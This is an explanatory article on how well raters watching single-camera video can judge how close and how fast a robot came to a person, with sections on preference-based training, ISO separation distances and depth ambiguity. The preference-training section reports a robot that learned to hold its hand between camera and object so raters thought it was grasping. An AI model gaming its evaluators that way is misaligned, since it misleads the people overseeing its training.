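# Judging from video how close and how fast a robot came to a person

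## How robots come to be rated from video clips

Robot developers often judge a robot's behaviour from video. People called raters watch clips of the robot and approve them, reject them or prefer one to another. Developers use these ratings to compare versions of the robot's control software and to train the robot to do what raters like. If the robot works near people, a rater would want to know how close it came to somebody and how fast it was closing in. Clips often come from a single camera, which does not measure distance, even though they seem to show both closeness and speed.

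### From ratings to a trained robot

Much of robot training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to get more of it. Someone has to supply the rule that computes the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. For tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody quite knows how to write the rule, and a robot trained on a rough substitute tends to satisfy the substitute without doing the task as intended.

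*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the written rule with human comparisons. Others had tried the idea on simpler problems, but this paper applied it to large neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Most later methods for rating robots from clips follow the same general approach.

The cycle begins with the robot acting under its current policy, the program that turns what it senses into movements. Software cuts short clips from the recording and shows them to a rater in pairs. In these experiments, each clip lasted 1 to 2 seconds, and raters averaged 3 to 5 seconds per pair. They could choose one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data. The written instructions told them to judge only events they saw in the clip.

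A second program, the reward model, then learns to predict the choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the sum over the clip, R, determines how likely a rater is to prefer it:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the first clip's sum is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The policy then trains against the reward model, which scores behaviour thousands of times faster than any person could, and the new behaviour supplies new clips. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of a rater's time, and about 70 hours of simulated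 experience.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, so their model never treated a preference as more than 95% certain. This is a sensible allowance for inattention, which is equally likely to cause errors on any clip. It helps much less when a clip is misleading and every rater makes the same error.

The standard versions of the team's robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because raters cannot see torque in a video. Distance to a bystander is harder to deal with, because a rater will usually have some impression of it, which may be wrong.

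OpenAI reported that one robot in this work, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. If raters prefer such clips, the reward model scores them highly and the policy produces more of them. (A later section covers the theory of raters who see only part of what happened.) The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters estimate depth. OpenAI didn't report how many ratings were mistaken, so the case shows that errors in judging depth can affect training, but not how common they are.

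### Current practice

Rating from video has since become a way of testing robots as well as training them. In *RobotArena ∞*, Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real robot scenes, each from a single fixed-camera image, and ran six robot policies in them, each also using one fixed camera. Crowdworkers then watched pairs of clips with the same starting position and instruction, and chose the policy that performed better overall or declared a tie. They also had to write down a reason, which the researchers say made their answers more accurate. The ranking is based on 8,749 comparisons. Raters asked which policy performed better overall must decide for themselves how much a close pass should count, if they notice one.

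Other researchers ask about safety directly. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed raters two full recordings of a robot arm and let them choose what to compare, such as speed, carefulness or safety. The robot itself used two camera views. For one task, moving toast to a plate with a spatula, raters made more than 1,400 judgments about 295 pairs of recordings, under 41 labels. On four real table-top tasks, policies trained on such judgments beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points, so the judgments can substantially affect what a robot does. Safety around a person is harder to judge from video than whether the toast reached the plate, because the toast stays there for the rest of the clip, while the robot's closest moment to a person may last only a few frames.

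A careful rating procedure cannot correct for misleading footage. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), six raters each judged 20 scenes for each of two tasks, comparing unlabelled clips from two policies shown side by side in random order. The raters showed no bias towards left or right, and they agreed moderately, at 0.45 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. These precautions help guard against prejudice and carelessness, but all six raters saw the same footage, so if a camera angle makes a gap look wider than it was, they may agree and all be wrong.

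Sometimes the evaluator watches the robot in person. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators ran the robots themselves, scored how far each attempt succeeded, and stated which of two policies they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, the preference and the scores did not match. In one case, both policies finished the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that finished on the first try. A preference evidently reflects how the robot did the job, which a score for the result can miss.

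Rating video takes people a lot of time, and vision-language models, AI models that take images or video with text and answer in text, now do part of it. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to grade a whole recording from 1 to 5 for progress on the task. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks using the model's grades, and compared the results with those from training on a person's judgments of success or failure.

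| Source of the reward | Moving a toy onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Human rater | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The figures are success rates over 20 trials each, so differences of about ten points are weak evidence. Overall, though, it is fairly clear that the quality of the ratings affects the robot's behaviour. The top grade, 5, requires that the final state satisfy everything in the task description. An arm that swept past someone's face and then put the toy neatly on the towel could earn a 5, unless the instruction had mentioned the person.

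Models also tend to receive less of the video than a person would. *Robometer* (2026) describes a model that rates one of two recordings as better after software has reduced each to a fixed number of frames, so longer recordings have wider gaps between frames. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 automatic evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Up to three cameras filmed each robot, but the evaluators mostly received one view at a time, at one frame per second. The researchers showed the general-purpose models two successive frames and asked whether the task was closer to completion or further from it in the second. In a separate test, they showed these models the whole series and asked for a completion figure from 0 to 100 at every frame.

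Neither version let the model decline to answer. The two-frame instructions permitted only the answers +1 and −1, and told the model to choose the direction the visual evidence best supported when that evidence was ambiguous. Yet Liang and colleagues found that over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. When a view showed nothing relevant, most of the evaluators that compared two frames still reported progress. None of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient. The human raters of 2017 did have a "can't tell" button, but a rater will press it only if the clip looks doubtful, and the clip of the false grasp presumably did not.

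*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which used a vision-language model to rate a simulated arm, chose a camera position for each task and made the robot transparent so that it could not block the view of the drawer, door or button. That would have dealt with the hand in front of the object, but a real robot can't be made transparent.

### What a camera records

A camera's lens sends the light arriving from each direction to one place on a flat sensor. That place depends only on the direction, so a lamp straight ahead appears in the centre of the image whether it is two metres away or twenty.

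The arithmetic is short. Let a point lie a distance Z in front of the camera and a distance X to the side. It appears in the image at

x = f · X / Z

pixels from the centre, where f is the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels, a number that describes how strongly the lens magnifies. With f = 1,000, a point 1 m to the side and 4 m ahead appears 250 pixels from the centre. So does a point 2 m to the side and 8 m ahead. The image preserves the ratio of X to Z and loses both distances. People recover some of what is missing from familiar sizes, shadows, and where things touch the floor, which is why flat pictures look deep to us, but these are inferences, and they can go wrong.

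A video is a series of still images, or frames. At 30 frames a second, a new frame begins about every 33 milliseconds. For each frame, the camera's sensor collects light for a short time, called the exposure. An object that moves during the exposure leaves a smear, called motion blur. The video does not record anything that happens between one exposure and the next.

### The example

One encounter serves as the example throughout. A mobile base, a wheeled robot 0.5 m wide, drives past a standing person at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and misses the person by 0.10 m. One camera films the encounter from 4 m away at 30 frames a second, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

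At that distance, the base is 125 pixels wide when seen square on, and a 0.10 m gap lying straight across the view covers 25 pixels. The base travels 5 cm between frames and, if each exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, 1.5 cm during the exposure. In a 1.5-second clip, about the length that raters saw in 2017, it travels 2.25 m, enough to arrive, pass and leave. At one frame per second, it would move 1.5 m between frames, so one frame could show it 0.75 m short of the person and the next 0.75 m beyond, with no frame showing the pass.

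A rater may watch a full clip, see a robot drive smoothly past someone, and approve it. Whether that approval is useful for judging safety depends partly on what the clip hides about the smallest distance between the robot and the person, and about how fast that distance shrank. It also depends on how often raters approve clips that hide this information.

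## Clearance, approach speed and near-collision defined

Two engineers could correctly report different distances for the example pass, 0.10 m and 0.60 m, if they measured between different points. Speed is just as ambiguous, and "near-collision" has no definite meaning without a stated threshold.

### Clearance

Clearance is the shortest distance between any point of the robot and any point of the person at a given moment. The robot includes its tool and whatever it is carrying. The minimum clearance is the smallest clearance during the encounter, which is 0.10 m in the example.

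Researchers often use a simpler quantity, the distance between one point on the robot and one on the person, such as their centres. The side of the example base is 0.25 m from its centre. If the person is 0.5 m wide at the shoulders, their shoulder is also 0.25 m from their centre. With a clearance of 0.10 m, the centre-to-centre distance is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.60 m, six times the clearance.

An arm makes the difference larger. Suppose the base carries an arm that reaches 0.8 m from its centre, and the gripper stops 0.10 m from the person's shoulder. If the centres are 1.15 m apart, a log of centre positions would show a separation of more than a metre while the gripper was almost touching the person.

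Some published distances have to be converted to clearance. For example, *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) gave the robot and the person one position each and calculated the straight-line distance between them. Clearance is that distance minus the parts of the line that fall inside the two bodies.

### Approach speed and time to collision

Approach speed is the rate at which clearance shrinks, and it can differ greatly from the robot's own speed. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s beside a person who walks at the same speed in the same direction has an approach speed of zero. A parked robot has an approach speed of 1.6 m/s if someone walks straight toward it at that speed.

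When a robot passes someone, the approach speed falls as the robot draws level. Let s be the distance that the front corner of the example base still has to travel before it is level with the person. Treating the nearest part of the person as a point gives

clearance = √(s² + 0.10²)

approach speed = 1.5 · s / clearance

With 1 m to go, the clearance is 1.00 m and the approach speed is 1.49 m/s. With 0.10 m to go, they are 0.14 m and 1.06 m/s. When the corner is level, the clearance is 0.10 m and the approach speed is zero, because the gap has stopped shrinking. Approach speed is zero at the closest point of any smooth pass, so measuring it there is not useful.

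Time to collision, which is clearance divided by approach speed, is more informative if one takes its lowest value during the encounter. For a straight pass at constant speed, the lowest value is

2 × minimum clearance / speed

and it occurs when s equals the minimum clearance. In the example it is 2 × 0.10 / 1.5, or about 0.13 s.

If the robot is heading straight for the person, time to collision is the time left before contact if neither changes speed or direction. In a pass, there would be no contact, so Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use the term "projected time to collision". They divide the distance between robot and pedestrian by the rate at which the two approach along the line joining them. The result is the time that would remain if the distance kept shrinking at its current rate.

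The lowest projected time to collision also depends on the choice of points. In the example, it is 2 × 0.60 / 1.5 = 0.8 s when measured between centres, again six times the figure based on clearance.

### The protective separation distance

Factory safety engineers need to know how far a person must be from a robot for it to stop in time. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls this the protective separation distance. *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, defines it as the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. Like clearance, it is measured to the robot's nearest dangerous part, not to its centre.

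Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In the example, the robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake steadily to a halt, and the last three terms total 0.2 m. The specification's standard value for the person's speed is 1.6 m/s.

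| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person can cover before the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | Distance the robot covers before it reacts | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.225 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | part of the 0.2 m |
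| Zd | Uncertainty about the person's position | part of the 0.2 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty about the robot's position | part of the 0.2 m |

The total is 1.215 m, about twelve times the actual clearance. A base following the formula would have started to stop about 0.8 s before it drew level with the person. It would have travelled another 0.375 m and halted about 0.84 m away.

Over half of the 1.2 m comes from Sh, which allows for a person walking towards the robot. One could object that the person was standing still and the base was never going to hit them. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that the specification also lets a system use the actual speeds of the robot and the person. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, such a system updates the distance whenever either of them moves, and engineers try to keep the distance short to avoid slowing the robot unnecessarily.

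Setting the person's speed to zero reduces the requirement to 0.575 m, which is still almost six times the 0.10 m clearance the base left. The person might also move, and someone who steps sideways at 1.6 m/s covers 0.10 m in about 0.06 s, before the robot has reacted.

### What the standards cover

ISO has since moved most of these requirements into a full standard, ISO 10218-2. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), devotes Annex L to the separation distance. The annex is normative, meaning that anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that developers can verify only a whole application as collaborative. An application includes the task and the workpiece as well as the robot, which is sensible because the same arm is more dangerous holding a knife than a sponge.

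The example base falls outside this standard if it works in a home, because ISO excludes household products and service robots that the public can access. Even in a factory, the standard doesn't cover the hazards created by a robot's mobility when it is mounted on a mobile platform. Other standards cover such machines: ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks and ISO 13482 for personal care robots. ISO/TS 15066 has a similar restriction, although ISO says its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

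The 1.2 m should also be treated as only a yardstick in a home for practical reasons. The formula needs a figure for how fast people approach, and for this ISO/TS 15066 refers to ISO 13855. The 2010 edition of that standard, *Safety of machinery*, covers walking and arm movements but leaves out running, jumping and falling. If a child runs at 3 m/s, Sh alone is 1.2 m and the total is almost 1.8 m. Factories can also install equipment to watch the space around a robot. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes external observer systems that do this. A home robot may have only its own sensors and be unable to see through a doorway.

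In other respects the formula is too strict for a home. Even a very slow robot that stops instantly once it reacts would need 1.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.36 m of separation, so it could never hand anyone a cup. For close work, ISO/TS 15066 has a separate mode, power and force limiting, which allows contact within set limits. An encounter inside the protective separation distance was therefore not necessarily dangerous, but the robot might not have been able to stop before the person reached it.

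### Where researchers draw the line

A near-collision is an encounter without contact in which clearance or time to collision fell below a stated threshold. In *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video*, Manglik, Weng and colleagues (2019) wanted to predict collisions between pedestrians and a suitcase-shaped robot that a visually impaired person pushes along. They could not reasonably ask thousands of people to walk into the robot, so they recorded a near-collision whenever someone was within 1 m of it.

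The researchers pushed a prototype of the suitcase robot through three university buildings, recording video at 10 frames a second. They used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect when somebody came within a metre of it. This produced 13,658 video segments. The one-metre rule applies regardless of direction of travel, so it includes a person walking ahead of the suitcase at the same speed. The researchers recognised that such a person might pose no risk of collision, but wanted the robot to take account of anybody that close.

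They define time to near-collision as the time until somebody enters the 1 m circle, so it reaches zero when that person is still 1 m away. Their best program estimated it from six frames taken by a camera on the platform, with an average error of 0.75 s. The example base travels 1.1 m in that time.

Other researchers use other distances. In their stability study, Jafari and colleagues reported how much of the robot's path lay within 1.2 m of the person. Pandey and colleagues divided the space around a person into zones, the innermost ending at 0.46 m. The example pass is within both limits if measured by clearance, but its centre-to-centre distance of 0.60 m is within only the 1.2 m limit. Anyone who uses near-miss labels, such as those in the benchmark TouchSafeBench, needs to know both the threshold and the points between which the distance is measured.

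### Comfort and danger

Some thresholds come from asking people how they felt. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk along a hallway 3.2 m wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. An operator steered it past them by remote control at a constant 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, though the volunteers believed it was driving itself. The volunteers rated their comfort from 1 to 5, and 158 trials were usable.

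The researchers compared these ratings with the robot's motion using a statistic called distance correlation, which ranges from 0, for unrelated quantities, to 1. The "distance" in its name does not refer to the robot's distance from the person. The correlation with comfort was 0.269 for the lowest projected time to collision, 0.219 for minimum distance and 0.214 for the robot's speed. All three correlations were statistically significant, but none was strong.

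Time to collision's small lead over distance disappeared when the researchers sorted the trials with simple cut-offs. The odds that a volunteer was comfortable were 2.3 times higher when the robot stayed at least 1.0 m away, and 2.0 times higher when the projected time to collision stayed at or above 0.7 s. Only the distance result was statistically significant, and only just. The researchers chose both cut-offs by inspecting the same trials they tested them on, so the cut-offs would probably do worse with new volunteers.

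The stability study isn't independent confirmation, because it apparently involved the same 32 people. The ages, the numbers of men and women and the robot-trust scores all match. It did include trials in which the robot steered itself. The correlation between comfort and projected time to collision was 0.46 for a steering method based on that time, and 0.33 for the remote-controlled runs at 1.4 m/s. The correlation was not significant for the runs at 2.8 m/s or for a steering method based on distance.

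The remote-controlled runs give a better reason to consider time as well as distance. The average minimum distance did not differ significantly between the lower speed (0.95 m) and the higher speed (1.02 m), but the average comfort rating fell from 4.04 at the lower speed to 3.56 at the higher one.

Comfort is still a poor substitute for safety, because people can feel comfortable during a pass that Manglik and colleagues would count as a near-collision. In the comfort study, the robot came within 1.0 m of the volunteer in 83 of the trials used to test that cut-off, and the volunteers rated their comfort 4 or 5 in 48 of these (58%). The percentage could be lower among the public, because the participants had volunteered to walk towards a robot and reported more trust in robots than people generally do.

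A robot that moves cautiously can also make people uncomfortable. Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, ran 200 trials with ten volunteers, all young men. Two of the four steering methods slowed the robot early and brought it almost to a halt just before it reached the pedestrian. Some volunteers took this for hesitation and reported more discomfort. Smoothness seems to matter as well. In the stability study, volunteers preferred the remote-controlled robot at 1.4 m/s to the one that steered by projected time to collision, and rated the remote-controlled robot as smoother, even though the other kept about the same distance and left more time.

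Pandey and colleagues allow for such differences between people. Their index adjusts the distance between robot and person for the robot's stopping distance, then applies an exponent fitted to each person's ratings, so identical motion can give two people different scores. In a simulated rescue with 61 participants, some watched the robot and others played casualties it carried away. The casualties felt less safe as they gained experience with the robot. Asking a rater whether a pass looked comfortable is therefore different from asking whether it was a near-collision.

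### Hard cases

The table applies three tests to four encounters. Distance and time in it are based on clearance, and every robot is assumed to have the same reaction time, braking rate and allowances as the example base. The 0.7 s limit is the cut-off from the comfort study, used here as a threshold for near-collisions.

| Encounter | Under 1 m? | Under 0.7 s? | Inside the protective separation distance? |
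|---|---|---|---|
| The example base passes at 1.5 m/s with 0.10 m to spare | Yes | Yes (0.13 s) | Yes (1.2 m) |
| A robot creeps towards a person at 0.05 m/s and stops 5 cm away | Yes | No (1 s) | Yes (0.38 m) |
| A robot passes at 3 m/s, just over 1 m away | No | Yes (0.67 s) | Yes (2.5 m) |
| A robot and a person travel side by side at 1.4 m/s, 0.8 m apart | Yes | No (not approaching) | Yes (1.1 m) |

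The example pass no longer counts as a near-collision if distance is measured between centres, which is closer to what Jafari and colleagues did. Its time to collision is then 0.8 s, above the 0.7 s limit.

The distance test flags the slow robot at 5 cm, the time test flags the fast one at 1 m, and there is a case for taking both seriously. The fast robot leaves little time to correct a mistake. The slow robot leaves more time but almost no room, and how much that matters depends on more than distance and time. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes contact that clamps part of the body from contact in which the body can recoil. A robot that moves slowly toward someone in the middle of a room may be harmless, but the same movement could trap a person standing against a wall.

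When a person walks toward a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s, all of the approach speed comes from the person. The protective separation distance doesn't apply, because ISO defines it for moving parts. If the person touches the arm, the encounter is a collision, and if they stop just short of it, it is a near-collision. Both terms apply regardless of who was at fault. The clearance and approach speed could be the same whether the robot froze because it detected someone coming, as a safety engineer would want, or had parked its gripper at head height in a doorway.

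## Why one camera cannot fix the distance between robot and person

Every test for a near-collision needs a distance in metres. A clip from one camera records only the direction to each point, and many distances fit the same direction. Researchers call this depth ambiguity. It follows from the camera formula, x = f · X / Z, where x is the point's horizontal position in the image, f is the focal length, X is the point's sideways distance from the camera's axis, and Z is its depth. For a fixed f, x depends only on the ratio of X to Z.

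A point can therefore move along its line of sight, the straight line from the camera through the point, without changing position in the image. A whole object can also look the same from further away if it is proportionally larger. For example, a base 0.625 m wide at 5 m covers the same 125 pixels as the example base at 4 m. The distances of the robot and the person can vary independently, so the same image could show a person with a small robot right beside them, or the same person with a slightly larger robot a metre further back.

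A better camera doesn't solve this. Extra pixels measure each direction more finely, but direction is still all they measure.

### Foreshortening

Suppose a gap of length g, centred at a distance r from the camera, makes an angle θ with the line of sight. Only the part of the gap that lies across the view takes up room in the image, and the length of that part is g · sin θ. The apparent gap, the space between the two outlines in the image, is therefore about

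f · g · sin θ / r

pixels. For the 0.10 m gap at 4 m, this gives:

| Angle between the gap and the line of sight | Apparent gap |
|---|---|
| 90° (side-on) | 25 pixels |
| 45° | 18 pixels |
| 20° | 9 pixels |
| 5° | 2 pixels |
| 0° (end-on) | none |

A rater who sees a gap of 9 pixels cannot conclude that the real gap is 0.10 m, because a 1 m gap at an angle of 2 degrees also spans about 9 pixels.

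In the example, the gap at the closest moment is at right angles to the base's path. A camera filming the base as it crosses the picture from left to right therefore points along that gap. The clip would show the base's movement clearly but would not show the 0.10 m gap.

### What a visible gap guarantees

Foreshortening makes gaps look smaller, so a visible gap does at least set a minimum for the clearance. Let α be the smallest angle, measured at the camera, between the outline of the robot and the outline of the person, and assume it is less than 90 degrees. Let r be the distance from the camera to the nearest point of whichever body is nearer. Then

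clearance ≥ r · sin α

To prove this, let P on the robot and Q on the person be the two points closest to each other, so that the distance between them is the clearance. The distance p from the camera to P is at least r. The lines of sight to P and Q meet at an angle β, which is at least α because α is the smallest angle between the outlines.

Q could be anywhere along its line of sight, so its smallest possible distance from P is the distance from P to that line. If β is less than 90 degrees, the perpendicular from P to the line has length p · sin β, which is at least r · sin α. If β is 90 degrees or more, the closest point on the line is the camera itself, at a distance p, which is also at least r · sin α. In both cases, Q is at least r · sin α from P.

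In the example, outlines 5 degrees apart are about 87 pixels apart. At 4 m, this means the clearance is at least 4 × 0.087 = 0.35 m. The 25-pixel gap gives a minimum of 0.10 m, which equals the actual clearance because the gap is side-on. The 9-pixel gap gives a minimum of only 0.03 m, which is correct but too small to be very useful.

A 5-degree gap between the outlines of the robot and the person guarantees that they are at least 0.17 m apart if they are 2 m from the camera, and at least 0.70 m apart if they are 8 m from it. A rater therefore needs the range to turn the angle into a distance, but a cautious low figure is enough. If both bodies were certainly at least 3 m away, 5 degrees guarantees 0.26 m. The guarantee also requires complete outlines. If a table or the edge of the picture hides the robot's forearm, the hidden part may be closer to the person than anything in view.

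*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) proves a similar result for robots that locate people with one camera: the sideways part of the distance between robot and person never exceeds the full distance along the ground. A robot that stops whenever the sideways distance is short will therefore never miss a person who is close, provided it has the correct positions.

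This rule was tested on the recorded positions of 898 pedestrians in three outdoor scenes, with simulated stationary robots added. It missed none of the dangerous encounters, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were necessary, depending on the scene and the distance that counted as dangerous. At the other stops, the person was well in front of the robot or well behind it.

Taiwo and Ekechi also give a formula for the share of stops that are necessary when people are spread evenly over a deep scene. It is π(τ + R) / 2D, where τ is the distance that counts as dangerous, R is the robot's radius and D is the depth of the scene. With τ = 0.5 m, R = 0.3 m and D = 10 m, the share is about 13%. A rater who rejected every clip with a narrow apparent gap would catch most near-collisions, but in a scene like that most of the rejected clips would be harmless, and few developers would accept this for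 long.

### When the outlines overlap

If the outlines touch or overlap, α and the guaranteed clearance are both zero. The robot may have hit the person or passed a metre away.

What the rater believed beforehand then matters a great deal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, says that

odds after the clip = odds before the clip × (chance of this clip if the pass was close / chance of this clip if it was not)

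If a close pass and a distant one would produce the same clip, watching it doesn't change the odds that the pass was close. Suppose a rater thinks that one pass in 50 comes within 0.10 m of the person. After watching such a clip, the rater should still put the chance at 1 in 50, and will probably approve it. This is reasonable for any single clip, but the rater will then approve every near-collision that produces such a clip.

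Real clips are seldom completely ambiguous about distance, and a rater may pick up hints from how calmly the person stands or how smoothly the robot moves. But these hints mostly reflect whether the people involved expected trouble. A person facing away from a robot may stand calmly because they don't know it is there.

Raters may not notice that they are guessing the distance. Ouhnana and Kingdom (2016) point out in *Objects Versus Shadows as Influences on Perceived Object Motion* that one image on the retina fits many interpretations, yet what we see seldom seems ambiguous.

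### Errors of scale

Raters know roughly how tall people are, which helps them judge range. If a person's outline is 425 pixels tall and the rater assumes a height of 1.70 m, the formula gives a range of 1,000 × 1.70 / 425 = 4 m. The range has the same percentage error as the assumed height, so assuming a height 10% too great puts the person at 4.4 m. That error of 0.4 m is four times the clearance in the example.

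Misjudging the person's size and distance matters less if the rater makes the same error about the robot. Suppose the robot passes between the camera and the person, with its far side 3.9 m from the camera and the person at 4 m, leaving a gap of 0.10 m. If the rater judges everything in the scene to be 10% too big and too far away, the gap becomes 0.11 m, which is harmless. But a rater who places the robot correctly and the person at 4.4 m will see a gap of 0.5 m. Few raters know the robot's dimensions, so there is little reason to expect the two errors to match.

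Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *MonoLoco*, calculated how much error the variation in human height makes unavoidable. MonoLoco is a program that estimates the positions of pedestrians from single images. If it assumes that everyone has the average height, its error for a particular person is

error = true distance × |1 − average height / true height|

The heights come from a study of 63,000 European adults, in which men averaged 178 cm and women 165 cm, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm in both groups. With these heights, the average error is about 4.6% of the distance from the camera, or 0.18 m at 4 m. Teenagers add to the error, since a 14-year-old boy has reached only about 90% of his adult height.

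Bertoni and colleagues describe this limit as surprisingly low, and for a self-driving car 30 m from a pedestrian it probably is. But for a robot that passes within 0.10 m of a person, the unavoidable average error of 0.18 m is larger than the distance being measured. The program's actual errors were larger still. In one test on street scenes, it misplaced people within 10 m of the camera by an average of 0.74 m, while not knowing their height would account for at most 0.46 m even at 10 m. *Perceiving Humans* (2020) describes a more accurate successor, but uses the same height-based limit as its target.

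The limit applies only to distance estimates based on body size. A single camera can give a better estimate if the video also shows where the person's feet meet the floor.

### Cues to depth, and what happens to them in mid-air

If the camera is 1.5 m above a flat floor and points horizontally, a spot on the floor at distance Z appears 1,000 × 1.5 / Z pixels below the centre of the image. This is 375 pixels at 4 m, 366 pixels at 4.1 m and 300 pixels at 5 m. If a robot's wheels and a person's feet are both in view about 4 m away, a 0.10 m difference in depth puts them 9 pixels apart vertically, which a careful viewer could notice.

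Floor contact works well for estimating depth in software too. Taiwo and Ekechi compared a method based on people's positions on the ground with one based on their body size. In two outdoor scenes, the typical depth error was 0.55 m and 0.44 m for the ground method, compared with 1.71 m and 1.37 m for the body-size method. Sideways errors were only 0.20 to 0.26 m for both methods, as expected, because a camera records directions.

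This cue is missing for a robot arm, because the gripper doesn't touch the floor. A gripper 1.2 m above the floor and 4 m away appears 75 pixels below the centre of the image, and so does one 1.125 m above the floor and 5 m away. A rater who misjudges the gripper's height by 7.5 cm can therefore misjudge its distance by a metre. A gripper at the same height as the camera appears level with the centre of the image at every distance.

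People seem to treat height in the picture as a sign of distance. Kubota and Fukiage (2025), in *Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks*, found that people looking at indoor photographs judged points at the bottom of a picture to be over four metres closer than equally distant points at the top. This habit is sensible for things standing on a floor, but it could make a raised gripper seem further from the camera than it is. The gap between gripper and person would then look too small if the person is behind the gripper, and too large if the person is in front.

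A shadow can replace floor contact as a cue to an object's position. If the light comes from above, the shadow falls beneath the object and shows where on the floor it would land. To test how strongly viewers rely on this cue, Ouhnana and Kingdom showed five observers two-second animations of a ball moving across a textured surface and asked them to mark where it would cross a goal line at the edge. The ball always moved the same way relative to its starting point, but its shadow took one of four paths. As the shadow's path diverged from the ball's, the observers marked a different depth and height. Replacing the shadow with a second ball also shifted their answers, though less consistently.

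In another experiment, reported in *Activation of the Human MT Complex by Motion in Depth*, a moving shadow made a square seem to move towards the viewer and away again. The shadow was not quite optically correct, but no participant reported that anything looked unreal. A robot's shadow can therefore help a rater judge depth if there is only one and it is clear. Under several ceiling lights, an arm may cast several faint shadows, and the rater might match the wrong one to the gripper, or it may cast none that the camera picks up.

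Occlusion, where one object hides part of another, works as well for an arm as for a base. If the gripper hides part of a person's chest, it must be nearer to the camera than the chest. But the handbook chapter *Depth Perception (2018)* distinguishes knowing which of two things is closer from knowing by how much, and occlusion gives only the first. The gripper could be 5 cm or a metre in front of the chest.

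Familiar size helps viewers judge the distance to people more than to robot arms. Erkelens (2018), in *Multiple Photographs of a Perspective Scene Reveal the Principles of Picture Perception*, analysed pairs of photographs taken from different distances, with a familiar object made equally large in both. He concludes that viewers see the object at the same distance in both. Viewers who rely on size in this way need to know the object's true size, which is harder with robot arms because manufacturers sell arms of similar shape in several sizes.

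The last cue, motion parallax, requires a moving camera. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the image more than far ones. If it moves by 0.5 m, an object at 4 m shifts by 125 pixels and one at 4.1 m by 122. A fixed camera provides no parallax, and the arm's own movement is a poor substitute. *Visually perceived depth from single-dot circular trajectories* gives the example of a dot that moves in a circle, whose path is a straight line when seen from the side. A gripper that swings towards a person and back at camera height could likewise seem to move only left and right.

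To help judge the distance to a robot on a wheeled base, the rater can use the point where the wheels touch the floor and often a shadow directly underneath. If a fixed camera films an arm in mid-air, the rater may have little more than which objects are in front of which and a guess at the arm's size.

### How accurately people judge distances in pictures

Raters can probably judge the gap between robot and person in the flat picture quite well, but go wrong when they turn it into a real distance. In one experiment in *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*, 30 people judged the length of a horizontal line. Their average answer was 100.84% of the true length, with a standard deviation of 2.71%. An error of that size on a 25-pixel gap is less than one pixel.

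*Environment width robustly influences egocentric distance judgments* notes that relatively few studies have asked people how far away the objects in a picture are. Judging the distance between two objects is a further problem.

The experiment closest to robot rating is in *Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario Using a 360° Monoscopic Camera* (Weidensager, Brade and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen participants wore a headset that showed live video from a single camera on a mobile robot 0.6 m wide. They could drive the robot to within a metre of two objects, then said whether it would fit between them. Each participant judged five gap widths, four times each.

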